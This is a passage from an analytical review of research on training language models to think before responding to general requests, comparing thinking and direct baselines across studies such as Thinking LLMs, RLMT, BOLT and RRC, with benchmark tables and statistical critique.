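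Repeating the breakdown with another judge or prompt is a better test of a category's gain. Wu and colleagues repeated it with the generic prompt, and with STE as judge on 500 instructions per category. They also tested a model trained with STE as the judge. The table gives the ranks of selected categories in each version, from 1 (highest win rate) to 20 (lowest).

| Category | GPT-4, specific | GPT-4, generic | STE, specific | STE, generic | STE, generic, trained with STE |
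|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and translation | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reasoning | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Research and analysis | 1 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 14 |
| General knowledge | 7 | 16 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Health | 6 | 15 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Marketing and sales | 3 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 17 |
| Creative writing | 20 | 14 | 18 | 19 | 13 |

The abstract of *Thinking LLMs* lists marketing, health and general knowledge as categories that gained from thinking. Marketing ranked third in the main version but among the bottom four in every other version, so the claim about marketing is weakly supported. Health ranked in the lower half in all of those other versions. General knowledge ranged from first to sixteenth.

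Language and translation is the only category outside mathematics and reasoning that stayed near the top throughout. Wu and colleagues likewise list only these three as improving consistently, and they write that the order of categories changes so much between judges and prompts that it is hard to tell which benefits most. Language and translation was also the largest category in the training data, which may have helped. But the amount of training data can't be the whole explanation, because mathematics also improved consistently and made up only 2.2% of the training instructions.

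The results seem to depend heavily on the judge. For the specific prompt, GPT-4's and STE's rankings of all 20 categories have a Spearman correlation of only 0.29, below the roughly 0.45 needed for significance. STE's own rankings for the two prompts correlate at 0.82. Some of the disagreement between the judges must be noise, because GPT-4 judged fewer instructions, and each in only one order. But STE's consistency across prompts might come from a persistent preference for a certain kind of response rather than from accurate judgments of where thinking helps.

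Wu and colleagues also divided the AlpacaEval instructions into categories and saw large improvements in music and art, entertainment, and cooking. They warn that some categories may be too small. The 805 instructions average about 45 per category, which gives a margin of error of around 15 points.

### Thoughts became shorter

The models' thoughts got shorter during training, although the length penalty applied only to the response. With the generic prompt, the average thought length fell 61%, from 815 characters before training to 314 after four rounds. With the specific prompt, it fell 30%, from 2,125 to 1,494, mostly in the first round. The penalty may still have shortened the drafts within the thoughts, since a short response doesn't need a long draft.

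*Thinking Preference Optimization* (2025), a method with a very similar name, had a different effect. It trains models to prefer long reasoning over short, and words such as "wait" and "hmm" became more frequent after training. Wu and colleagues' method favors a longer thought only when a better response follows it.

Thoughts were longer for research, art and writing than for conversation, language, mathematics and general knowledge. Language and mathematics had the most consistent gains with some of the shortest thoughts, while creative writing had long thoughts and, if anything, some of the poorest results. With the specific thought prompt, the correlation between a category's thought length and its win rate was −0.83 when STE was the judge and −0.20 when GPT-4 was.

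Response length may partly explain this result, so it doesn't establish that long thoughts are harmful. A specific thought contains a draft, so it is longer for requests that need a long response, such as a game design or a business plan. After one round, the direct baseline's responses were nearly twice as long as the thinking model's, and the difference may have been greatest on these requests. STE also needed more length control than ArmoRM during training, which suggests that it favors long responses more strongly. It may therefore have favored the direct baseline on these requests partly because the responses were longer. This is a guess, since these breakdowns apparently had no correction for length, but it would also explain why marketing and creative writing did so badly with STE.

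### Mathematics by preference and by accuracy

Mathematics was among the categories that gained most consistently when a language model judged the responses. Wu and colleagues also measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with known answers. They asked each question in its ordinary form and again with an instruction to output only the number.

| Model | Ordinary question (%) | Number only (%) |
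|---|---|---|
| Direct, before training | 79.2 | 69.7 |
| Direct, trained on synthetic instructions | 77.6 | 51.3 |
| Thinking, before training | 77.1 | 57.2 |
| Thinking, generic prompt, synthetic | 78.2 | 21.4 |
| Thinking, generic prompt, UltraFeedback | 78.5 | 10.2 |
| Thinking, specific prompt, UltraFeedback | 70.6 | 43.4 |

On ordinary questions, the generic thinking models did about as well as the direct model. The specific thinking model, which had the best results on both chat benchmarks, was 7 points below the trained direct baseline. When the models had to output only a number, accuracy dropped for all of them, to as low as 10.2% for one of the thinking models. This is surprising because a thinking model can in principle do the calculation in its thought and then output only the number.

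Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to their training, in which only 2.2% of the instructions were mathematical and no judge could reliably check the answers. That could reasonably explain a general decline, but not why the specific model did worse on ordinary questions than a generic model trained on the same instructions. Its habit of drafting and evaluating answers may be the cause. In one of their examples, a user asked for a line of Python code that lists prime numbers. The model wrote a correct version in its first draft, criticised it as inefficient, and then produced two incorrect ones. The low scores on number-only questions may have a different cause, either because generic thoughts had shrunk to around 50 words, perhaps too few for a calculation, or because the instruction to output only a number suppressed the working in the thought as well.

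Evaluating a draft can also help. One GSM8K question asks for the profit on eight packs of five canvas bags, bought for $4 each and sold for $8 each. The direct baseline used a cost of $4 per pack instead of $4 per bag and gave a profit of $288. The thinking model made the same mistake in its draft, but then flagged the profit as absurdly large and gave the correct $160 in its response.

The preference gain and the accuracy results come from different questions, so both may be right. The thinking model might present solutions better without getting more of them right, or the judges might have missed errors. In either case, a preference gain on mathematics is not evidence of higher accuracy.

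Bhaskar and colleagues later found that a decline in mathematics can be avoided. Their models improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 difficult problems, after training against a preference reward model. But the models that thought before responding scored about the same as those that didn't, and sometimes lower. Neither experiment shows that thoughts trained on preferences make a model better at mathematics.

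### How far the result generalises

*Thinking LLMs* trained only one model, which had 8 billion parameters. A larger model might write more useful thoughts from the start, or it might already respond so well that a thought adds little. Wu and colleagues left larger models for later work. They also seem to have trained each setup only once, so it is unclear how much a lead of 2 or 4 points would change in a repeated run.

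The same version of GPT-4 judged responses for both chat benchmarks and the main breakdown by category, and no people judged them. GPT-4 was instructed to look for helpful, relevant and concise responses, while STE was instructed to look for depth, creativity and detail. These differences may explain some of the disagreement about categories, and they make it hard to predict which responses users would choose.

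On school mathematics, the direct baseline reasoned in its visible response. The untrained model often wrote out the arithmetic even when told to output only the number, so the comparison understates how much reasoning helps on such questions. A direct response to a translation request is less likely to include a rejected draft, so a hidden thought gives the model room to try a draft and revise it. This may partly explain why the language category did well, although Wu and colleagues didn't test it.

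### Replications and follow-ups

*Thinking LLMs* appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, but no independent group seems to have repeated the full experiment, with its four rounds and 20 categories. In a walkthrough also titled *Thinking LLMs*, the company Oxen.ai reproduced only the generation and judging of responses, with two responses per instruction and no training. The walkthrough's author found that Llama 3.1 8B struggled to follow the specific prompt and switched to a 70-billion-parameter model. This observation is informal, but Wu and colleagues also had difficulty keeping outputs in the right format with that prompt.

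*ThinkPatterns-21k* (2025) changes the method by fine-tuning models on ready-made examples of thoughts and responses, then evaluates the models' responses on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. These models learn to imitate a given pattern of thinking, whereas Wu and colleagues' models could drop any pattern that didn't lead to better responses.

*Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) revisits the decision to score only the response. Its method builds checklists for thoughts from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and adds a reward for meeting them to the usual reward. The experiments cover five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Using several families deals with one weakness of Wu and colleagues' experiment. But the experiments compare the method with the original models, DPO, and DAPO, a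 variant of GRPO. These comparisons test whether rewarding the thought improves on ordinary preference training, and can't show which requests are answered better with thinking than with a direct response.

Bhaskar and colleagues came closest to replicating this experiment, since they also trained matched models with and without thoughts. They used DPO among other methods, but got higher scores from online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from fresh responses throughout training.

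## Reinforcement learning against a reward model, with and without thinking

Bhaskar and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), combines the long thoughts of models trained on mathematics and code with the reward model of ordinary preference training. Wu and colleagues had trained a single model, but Bhaskar and colleagues trained two families of models from several starting points with three algorithms. They paired every thinking model with a direct baseline, which gives 18 matched comparisons.

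### Building the pairs

The experiments use Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each in two versions. The base version has only learned to continue text, and the instruct version has had further training from its developer to follow instructions. None of these models writes thoughts in the required format without help, so Bhaskar and colleagues tried two ways of getting them started:

- With a warm start, the model first imitates examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, responded to about 6,000 prompts. Outsiders can't see its real thoughts, so Bhaskar and colleagues told it to write out a detailed plan and then the response. The thinking model learned to imitate both, and the direct baseline learned to imitate only the response.
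- Without a warm start, a base model gets a short instruction describing the format, and reinforcement learning begins at once. Bhaskar and colleagues call this the zero setting.

Reinforcement learning then used about 7,500 prompts, mostly conversational requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each prompt, the model wrote eight outputs, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model called Skywork scored the responses. The direct baseline used the same prompts, reward model and number of updates.

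The warm start may put the direct baseline at a slight disadvantage, because it trains the model to imitate responses that Gemini planned before writing but leaves out the plans. The zero pairs are the cleanest comparisons in the set because neither model goes through this imitation step.

### Six pairs trained with GRPO

The main results come from GRPO. Besides the three chat benchmarks (WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and the second version of Arena-Hard), Bhaskar and colleagues used four other tests:

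- A creative writing test asks for 96 story chapters under various constraints, and GPT-4.1 scores them from 0 to 100.
- PopQA has about 14,000 short factual questions, many about obscure people and things.
- IFBench has 294 prompts with unusual constraints that a program can check, such as including three numbers in the 22nd sentence.
- MMLU-Redux is a corrected selection of 5,700 MMLU questions.

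The table gives the thinking model's score minus the direct baseline's.

| Starting model | Chat average | Creative writing | PopQA | IFBench | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, warm start | +3.3 | −3.3 | +5.8 | −2.1 | +0.5 |
| Qwen base, warm start | +3.7 | +4.8 | −1.6 | +2.1 | −5.5 |
| Llama instruct, warm start | +8.2 | +0.7 | +2.2 | +1.0 | −1.7 |
| Qwen instruct, warm start | +7.4 | +3.0 | +0.6 | +3.1 | −1.6 |
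| Llama base, zero | +5.8 | +1.5 | +1.7 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Qwen base, zero | +5.5 | +3.3 | −1.0 | +2.0 | −0.1 |
| Average | +5.7 | +1.7 | +1.3 | +1.4 | −1.2 |

In their abstract, Bhaskar and colleagues claim that thinking consistently outperforms the standard method, with gains of 3 to 7 points on chat and 1 to 3 points on other tasks such as creative writing and general knowledge. The chat results support this claim, and two pairs exceed the claimed range. The average gain on creative writing is also within the claimed range, but individual pairs range from a loss of 3.3 points (84.2 to 80.9) to a gain of 4.8. The claim about general knowledge is true for only one of the two tests. Thinking models scored slightly higher on PopQA but slightly lower on MMLU-Redux, where the largest gap was between a direct model at 72.8 and a thinking model at 67.3.

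Thinking raised the average score across all seven benchmarks by 2.8 points, and about 85% of that gain came from the three chat benchmarks. The average gain on the other four was less than a point.

With 294 prompts, two models can easily differ by 6 points on IFBench by chance, so none of the six IFBench differences is strong evidence on its own. PopQA and MMLU-Redux have thousands of questions, so the differences of more than 5 points there are far outside sampling error. But sampling error covers only the choice of questions, and a repeated training run could also give different scores. Bhaskar and colleagues can't have repeated many runs, since they report 40 and the 18 pairs alone need 36.

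### Comparing points across chat benchmarks

Thinking raised WildBench scores by 7.5 points on average, AlpacaEval 2 scores by 6.7 and Arena-Hard scores by 2.7. A point does not mean the same thing on all three benchmarks, so the smaller gain on Arena-Hard does not by itself show that thinking helps much less with its requests, many of which involve mathematics or code.

WildBench's 200-point scale is twice as wide as the others. If we halve its gains to put them on the same scale, the average chat gain drops from 5.7 to 4.4 points.

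Arena-Hard has the opposite problem. The direct baselines beat its strong reference responses only 13% of the time on average, and two models that both lose nearly every comparison can't have very different win rates. The Bradley-Terry model converts each pair of averages into an estimated head-to-head result. On AlpacaEval 2, where the average rose from 43.9% to 50.6%, thinking models would win about 57% of direct comparisons with their baselines. On Arena-Hard, where it rose from 13.2% to 15.9%, they would win about 55%. These estimated gains are similar, so there is little sign that thinking helped less on the harder and more technical requests.

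Neither figure shows which types of chat requests improved. Bhaskar and colleagues report a single score for each chat benchmark, and each benchmark mixes advice, writing, information and code. Wu and colleagues' results for 20 categories are uncertain, but they are more informative on this question.

### Twelve more pairs

Bhaskar and colleagues repeated all six comparisons with DPO and with PPO. Their version of DPO makes its preference pairs from the model's own responses, as Wu and colleagues' did, but samples them only once, before training. Putting the three algorithms together gives a better idea of which gains are reliable:

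| Test | Average gain, 6 GRPO pairs | Average gain, 12 DPO and PPO pairs | Pairs in which thinking led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat average | +5.7 | +3.9 | 17 of 18 |
| PopQA | +1.3 | +1.7 | 16 of 18 |
| Creative writing | +1.7 | +3.3 | 15 of 18 |
| IFBench | +1.4 | +2.1 | 15 of 18 |
| MMLU-Redux | −1.2 | −3.5 | 6 of 18 |

Thinking raised the chat average in 17 of the 18 pairs, and the two models tied in the other. The pairs share warm starts, prompts and a reward model, so they are not 18 independent tests. Even so, luck in training would be a poor explanation for such a one-sided result on chat.

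The smaller gains on PopQA, IFBench and creative writing look more convincing here than in the GRPO results alone. The effect of thinking on creative writing still varies widely with the algorithm. For the warm-started Llama base model, thinking lowered the score by 3.3 points with GRPO and by 1.7 with DPO, but raised it by 10.6 with PPO.

Two Llama zero pairs account for most of the average loss on MMLU-Redux. In the DPO pair, the direct baseline scored 47.3 and the thinking model 14.5, which pulled the thinking model's overall average below the baseline's (4.3 against 6.8). Guessing among four options would give about 25, so the thinking model probably often failed to give a valid answer. The median loss across all 18 pairs is less than a point. Thinking trained this way therefore typically helps little or not at all on multiple-choice knowledge questions, as Sprague and colleagues' results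 for chain-of-thought prompting would suggest.

### Imitation or reinforcement?

The thinking models were already ahead on chat after the warm start, before any reinforcement learning. The next table shows results for the four warm-started GRPO pairs at both stages and adds three tests from the appendix: IFEval, MATH-500 and ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic grid puzzles. Each figure is the thinking model's average lead over its direct baseline.

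| Test | After the warm start | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chat average | +4.0 | +5.7 |
| Creative writing | +3.3 | +1.3 |
| PopQA | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| IFBench | +1.9 | +1.0 |
| MMLU-Redux | −0.7 | −2.1 |
| IFEval | +5.4 | +0.3 |
| MATH-500 | +7.1 | −1.6 |
| ZebraLogic | −0.3 | +0.4 |

Reinforcement learning meaningfully increased the advantage of thinking only on chat, the kind of request that the training prompts and reward model were chosen for. The increase on ZebraLogic was negligible. On mathematics and exact constraints, thinking had a clear advantage after imitation, but reinforcement learning eliminated it.

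The chat average hides a difference between base and instruct models. The lead shrank in the two base models, from 4.4 to 3.3 points for Llama and from 6.8 to 3.7 for Qwen. It grew in the instruct models, from 0.9 to 8.2 for Llama and from 4.0 to 7.4 for Qwen. Bhaskar and colleagues don't explain the difference.

In the zero pairs, training on preferences over responses was enough to make thinking useful. Before training, the two prompt formats gave almost the same chat scores. After GRPO, the thinking version scored 5.8 points higher for Llama and 5.5 points higher for Qwen. The models were given no examples of good thoughts to imitate, and the reward never scored their thoughts.

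Most of the progress on chat nevertheless came from reinforcement learning itself. GRPO raised the direct baselines' chat averages by 15 to 43 points, several times what thinking added. Bhaskar and colleagues report that a Llama base model trained with their recipe on about 7,000 prompts outperforms Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was trained on more than 25 million examples. The direct baseline also outperforms Meta's model, with a chat average of 32.1 against 10.1, so thinking isn't necessary for that result.

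In their comparison with Thought Preference Optimization, too, a better training method without thinking beat a weaker one with it. When they applied Wu and colleagues' method to the warm-started Llama base model, the model reached a chat average of 27.0, well below RLMT's 35.4 and also below the 32.1 of the GRPO model that didn't think.

### Exact constraints, mathematics and puzzles

The thinking models lost an average of 12.7 points on IFEval during GRPO, and the direct baselines lost 7.5. Among the final models, the thinking model scored 8.4 points higher than the direct baseline for the Qwen base model, and 0.4 to 4.1 points lower in the other three pairs.

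Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the decline to the reward model's trouble detecting violations. The thinking models' lead after the warm start supports this, since it suggests that thinking could help with constraints and that the reward then failed to preserve that use of thinking. This doesn't fully explain why the thinking models declined more than the others, unless it was because they started higher.

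*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) deals with the same weakness by combining two rewards. A program gives the response 0 or 1 for whether it met the constraints. A preference reward model also scores the response, and a logistic function maps that score to between 0 and 1 so that neither reward dominates. The paper describes combining the rewards as crucial for dedicated thinking models, because training on constraints alone makes them worse on Arena-Hard. This training recipe doesn't test whether thinking helps, but it suggests that neither reward can replace the other.

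On MATH-500, the direct baselines gained 10.9 points on average during GRPO and the thinking models only 2.3. The largest final gap was between the Llama instruct models, where the direct baseline scored 50.6 and the thinking model 45.2, although with 500 problems even this gap could be due to chance. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the lack of a thinking advantage to a reward model trained mostly on general chat. It's also possible, though they did not test this, that the direct baselines learned to show more of their working in the response, which would give them most of the benefit of thinking first on a math problem.

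On ZebraLogic, no GRPO model solved more than 11% of the puzzles, and thinking changed scores by at most 2 points in either direction. Aggarwal and colleagues had found gains of 26 points or more from thinking on puzzles, but in models that write far longer thoughts. RLMT models write short thoughts and were trained on conversational requests.

### The thinking budget

To test whether the amount of thinking matters, Bhaskar and colleagues varied the length of one trained model's thoughts at inference, using the warm-started Llama base model. Without intervention, it wrote about 260 tokens of thought per request. In one condition, they ended every thought at 127 tokens. In another, whenever the model stopped thinking before 513 tokens, they added a sentence telling it to re-analyse the plan and make a better response. The first row of the table is the direct baseline.

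| Length of thought | Chat average | Creative writing | PopQA | IFBench | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thought | 32.1 | 84.2 | 24.5 | 17.7 | 61.2 |
| At most 127 tokens | 27.2 | 73.3 | 30.2 | 17.6 | 56.3 |
| About 260 tokens | 35.4 | 80.9 | 30.3 | 15.6 | 61.7 |
| More than 512 tokens | 37.5 | 82.7 | 30.4 | 16.3 | 60.5 |

Cutting thoughts short lowered the model's chat score by 8 points, to well below the direct baseline. The model had learned to write plans of a certain length and had to respond from half a plan, so this doesn't mean that short thoughts are useless. Wu and colleagues' models learned to write much shorter thoughts and still beat their direct baseline on AlpacaEval 2.

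Extending the thoughts raised the chat score by 2.1 points. Most of the gain came from WildBench, which rose from 38.1 to 42.7, while AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 52.3 to 52.6. The added sentence also included an instruction to improve the plan, so the gain may come from revising rather than from length. On creative writing, the model scored 1.5 points below the direct baseline even with the longest thoughts.

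The thinking model's PopQA score stayed within 0.2 points regardless of the length of its thoughts, so its lead of nearly 6 points can't depend on long deliberation. The lead may come from a brief reminder at the start of the thought, or from a difference in what the two models learned. The direct baseline's score fell from 26.4 to 24.5 during GRPO while the thinking model's hardly changed, so part of the lead comes from the baseline's decline.

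Chat and creative writing scores rose consistently with more thinking, but IFBench scores were highest with the shortest thoughts and MMLU-Redux scores with the medium ones. Bhaskar and colleagues' conclusion that performance consistently improves with more thinking therefore doesn't hold for every benchmark. Their claim that chat needs far less thinking than mathematics, where models often use thousands of tokens, is better supported.

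In the zero Llama model, thoughts and responses both grew longer during training, whereas thoughts had shrunk in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Wu and colleagues penalised long responses, but the settings that Bhaskar and colleagues list include no such penalty. The growth therefore doesn't prove that the extra thinking was useful.

### Fifty prompts ranked by people

All the chat scores so far come from language-model judges. To check them, Bhaskar and colleagues picked 50 random WildBench prompts and ranked responses from three models without knowing which model wrote each one. The models were the thinking and direct versions of the warm-started Llama base model after GRPO, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an ordinary model about nine times larger. The thinking model won 62% of its comparisons with the direct baseline and 60% of those with the larger model.

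A win rate of 62% on 50 prompts means 31 wins and 19 losses. With p = 0.62, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula, which suits small samples, gives a 95% interval of

> [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n) ≈ 0.48 to 0.74

The interval runs from 48% to 74%, so it includes 50%. If people had no preference between the two models, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. The result is also compatible with people preferring the thinking model's responses nearly three times as often as the other model's. If the true rate is 62%, a study would need around 130 prompts to have an 80% chance of showing a significant difference.

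This pair also had the smallest chat gain of the six GRPO pairs. Its AlpacaEval 2 scores, 52.3% and 46.7%, imply a head-to-head win rate of about 56%, well inside the interval. The human result thus agrees with the automated one but is too imprecise to confirm it, and it doesn't test the larger gains of the instruct models. The researchers also seem to have done the ranking themselves. They couldn't see which model wrote a response, but their taste may differ from that of ordinary users.

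Human rankings and automated scores also differed when comparing the direct baseline with the 70-billion-parameter model. The direct baseline had a much higher automated WildBench score, at 33.2 against 16.3, but people preferred the larger model in 30 of 50 comparisons. That is weak evidence too, but it suggests that training against a reward model may improve automated scores more than human ratings. Bhaskar and colleagues noticed that the larger model's responses were very short, which generally counted against it but sometimes helped, for example on mathematical problems. They saw no significant difference in length between the thinking model and its direct baseline, so length probably doesn't explain the result of that comparison.

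Automated scores also depend on the reference response the judge uses for comparison. Bhaskar and colleagues scored WildBench a second time using responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model than GPT-4, as the reference. The average lead of thinking in the four warm-started GRPO pairs rose from 6.1 to 9.9 points. For the Qwen base model, it rose from 2.1 to 13.1. Thinking led with both references, but the Qwen result shows that the exact size of a WildBench gain is unreliable.

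The choice of judge can matter just as much. *SARL* (2026), which trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by rewarding the structure of its reasoning, had three language models score the same WildBench responses. The improvement over the starting model was 9.1 points according to GPT-4o, 5.3 according to GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.8 according to Claude 5 Sonnet. For a model trained with DPO, the change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 8.0, depending on the judge. The comparison has no baseline that answers without thinking, so it doesn't show whether thinking helps, but it is a good reason to use more than one judge in experiments that test this.

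### BOLT

Pang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *BOLT*, had trained models to think about general requests several months before RLMT. Their aim was to produce long thoughts without copying them from an existing thinking model, and their method has three stages:

1. They wrote ten examples of a prompt, a long thought and a response. The thoughts analysed the problem, made a plan, tried alternatives and reflected on the result. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct imitated these examples on a large set of difficult prompts. A reward model scored the responses, and the researchers discarded the lowest 30% and kept the best response to each prompt.
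2. They fine-tuned models on the resulting 220,000 examples.
3. They trained the models further with DPO, in several rounds. For each prompt the model wrote eight outputs, and ArmoRM, one of Wu and colleagues' two judges, scored only the responses. The best and worst became a preference pair.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score rose from 18.3 to 44.1 on a style-controlled version of Arena-Hard and from 32.1 to 43.0 on WildBench. Versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 70B also improved. Starting from the Llama base model gave nearly as good a result, scoring 41.3 on Arena-Hard.

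Pang and colleagues take these results as evidence that long thoughts play a critical role in solving complex problems. But they compared the trained models with the starting models, and didn't train a baseline in the same way to respond without thinking. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments, a version of the same Llama model trained to respond directly scored 25.7 points higher than Meta's original on the chat average. BOLT's gains could likewise come more from good examples and preference training on 33,000 prompts per round than from thinking. Mathematics and code also dominated the prompts in BOLT's first stage, and a significant portion of Arena-Hard is real coding problems, so it's uncertain how far the gains extend to advice or writing.

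The two projects ranked the algorithms differently. In BOLT, DPO scored 44.1 on Arena-Hard and PPO scored 37.4, but in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments, PPO usually beat DPO, and GRPO beat both. Pang and colleagues suggest that their reward model was noisy, and that DPO suffered less because it learned only from the best and worst of eight responses, where the scores are most reliable. Bhaskar and colleagues used a different reward model, which could explain the difference, but their DPO also differed from BOLT's in that it sampled responses only once.

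### A later study with direct baselines

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best independent check on RLMT, although its purpose was to make better use of generative reward models. These are language models that compare two responses in writing and then name the better one. They are good at choosing between responses but poor at scoring a single response, so *RRC* uses them to compare responses and gives higher rewards to those that win more comparisons. A version that needs less compute compares each response with a fixed set of reference responses.

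They used Bhaskar and colleagues' warm-start examples and reinforcement learning prompts, started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and ran every method with and without thinking. The reward models scored only the responses. This gave 14 matched pairs trained with GRPO. The table shows the thinking model's lead over its direct baseline for some of the pairs that used 8-billion-parameter reward models, and the average lead across all 14.

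| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | +3.7 | +0.2 | +2.1 | +5.0 | +2.4 |
| GRPO, ordinary reward model | +3.1 | +0.4 | +2.6 | +1.3 | +1.8 |
| GRPO, reference responses and repeated votes | +6.5 | +1.4 | +4.0 | +0.7 | +1.8 |
| Average of 14 GRPO pairs | +3.7 | +0.8 | +2.9 | +1.9 | +2.3 |

Thinking led in all 14 pairs on AlpacaEval 2, WildBench, MMLU-Redux and MATH-500, and in 12 of the 14 on Arena-Hard. The pairs share the same two warm-started models, so a lucky warm start would affect all of them. The results are still good evidence that the direction of the effect on chat replicates.

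The size of the effect did not replicate. For the same starting model, Bhaskar and colleagues found that the thinking version led by 13.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 after GRPO, while Wang and colleagues found a lead of about 3 points with an ordinary reward model. Bhaskar and colleagues' lead had grown from 1 point after the warm start. Wang and colleagues' lead was already 3.7 points after the warm start and on average no larger after reinforcement learning, so imitation of Gemini's plans could account for nearly all of it.

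The reward model is the most obvious explanation. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on about 40,000 preference examples, and their direct baseline with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model reached only 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 45.6% in RLMT. A reward model that does little to improve the direct baseline may also do little to improve the thinking model's planning. The thinking model's larger lead with the best ranking method is consistent with this, although the same method with a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave a lead of only 2.6 points. Raw WildBench scores can't be compared between the studies. Wang and colleagues' warm-started thinking model scored 46.6 and Bhaskar and colleagues' equivalent scored 14.3, so the two groups must have scored the benchmark differently.

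### Training with checklists, rubrics and mixed tasks

Other recent studies train models to think on general requests, but most are less informative about whether thinking helps, because they compare one way of thinking with another. For example, the comparisons in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* test its checklist reward for thoughts rather than the value of thinking itself. GPT-4o writes a checklist for each prompt before training, with items such as the user's intent, a trade-off or the context.

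*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) trains a single thinking model on mathematics, chat and instruction following together. Its chat-only comparison is RLMT, and its other single-task comparisons are also reasoning models, so none is a direct baseline without thinking. In two example outputs, one from mathematics and one from a chat benchmark, the thoughts lacked the clear step-by-step planning of models trained on one task. Two examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that the neat plans in RLMT's thoughts may reflect its training setup more than what chat requires.

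*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) comes closer to a test of thinking. Its model, based on Qwen3-8B-Base, writes a rubric for the request (a list of criteria that a good response should meet) and then writes the response. The experiments compare this with free-form reasoning and with answering without any intermediate reasoning, on tests that include both exact constraints and open-ended instructions. The paper describes the no-reasoning condition as prompting the model to answer directly. Unless that model also had the same reinforcement learning, a lead over it would combine the effect of writing a rubric with the effect of training. The comparison with free-form reasoning addresses the narrower question of whether writing a rubric helps more than the reasoning the model would otherwise have written.

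## How prompts, reward models and mathematical training change the gain

Many thinking models learned to think by solving mathematics problems for a verifiable reward, or by imitating a model that had. Bhaskar and colleagues tested several of these models on chat, where they should also do well if thinking is a general skill. The table compares three of them with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of similar size, and shows the results of giving two of the models preference-based training with thinking (RLMT).

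| Model | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.2 | 37.1 | 10.0 | 49.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (Qwen2.5-7B) | 4.9 | 35.4 | 8.5 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −29.8 | 16.2 | 6.3 | 40.1 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 15.8 | 47.7 | 17.5 | 68.4 |
| OpenThinker2-7B after RLMT | 21.7 | 52.7 | 18.7 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after RLMT | 46.3 | 50.5 | 20.8 | 75.6 |

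Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that thinking learned only on verifiable tasks does not generalise well to chat. The WildBench results support this, but results on the other benchmarks are more mixed. OpenThinker2 beat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 7 to 19 points on everything except WildBench. OpenThinker2 and DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter model both learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, yet they are 46 points apart on WildBench. Most of that difference must come from something other than mathematical thinking, such as the starting model or the rest of the training data.

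SimpleRL-Zoo's score also looks low partly because we compare it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had extensive training on chat. SimpleRL-Zoo started from a base model and was trained only on mathematics. The models that Bhaskar and colleagues trained on preferences alone are a fairer comparison because they started from the same base model. They scored 13.4 on WildBench without thinking and 22.2 with it. So preference training without thinking improved chat more than mathematical training with thinking did.

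RLMT improved OpenThinker2 by about 6 points on WildBench and hardly at all on creative writing. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that training on mathematics first and preferences second is not enough to make a model excel at both. There is no baseline here for OpenThinker2 trained to respond without thinking, so its result can't show how much thinking contributed.

### Mixing chat with mathematics

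In a cleaner test, Bhaskar and colleagues changed only the training problems. They took the same pair of warm-started Llama base models, one that thinks and one that responds directly, and trained them with GRPO on chat prompts, mathematics problems, or both in alternating batches. The reward model scored the chat responses, and a program checked the mathematics. They kept only mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, which a model solved in 20% to 80% of 16 attempts. Each run had 120 updates.

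| Training | MATH-500, direct | MATH-500, thinking | AlpacaEval 2, direct | AlpacaEval 2, thinking | WildBench, direct | WildBench, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | 13.0 | 18.8 | 26.8 | 29.7 | −10.6 | −1.6 |
| Chat | 18.8 | 19.4 | 46.7 | 52.3 | 33.2 | 38.1 |
| Chat and mathematics | 21.4 | 24.0 | 36.6 | 39.0 | 28.8 | 33.2 |
| Mathematics | 21.5 | 24.7 | 25.3 | 28.5 | −7.4 | −1.8 |

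Training on mathematics alone barely changed the thinking model's chat scores. It neither taught the model to plan better responses nor damaged the planning it had learned from the warm start. This is stronger evidence against transfer from mathematics to chat than the comparison of finished models, but it comes from one small model and a short run.

The mixed run kept nearly all of the improvement in mathematics but lost some of the improvement in chat, partly because it had only half as many chat batches. A thinking model trained only on 4,000 chat prompts, about as many as the mixed run used, reached 48.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 39.0% for the mixed run, so having fewer chat batches probably isn't the whole explanation. The mathematics batches also seem to have interfered with learning to chat, unless the chat-only model went through its prompts more than once.

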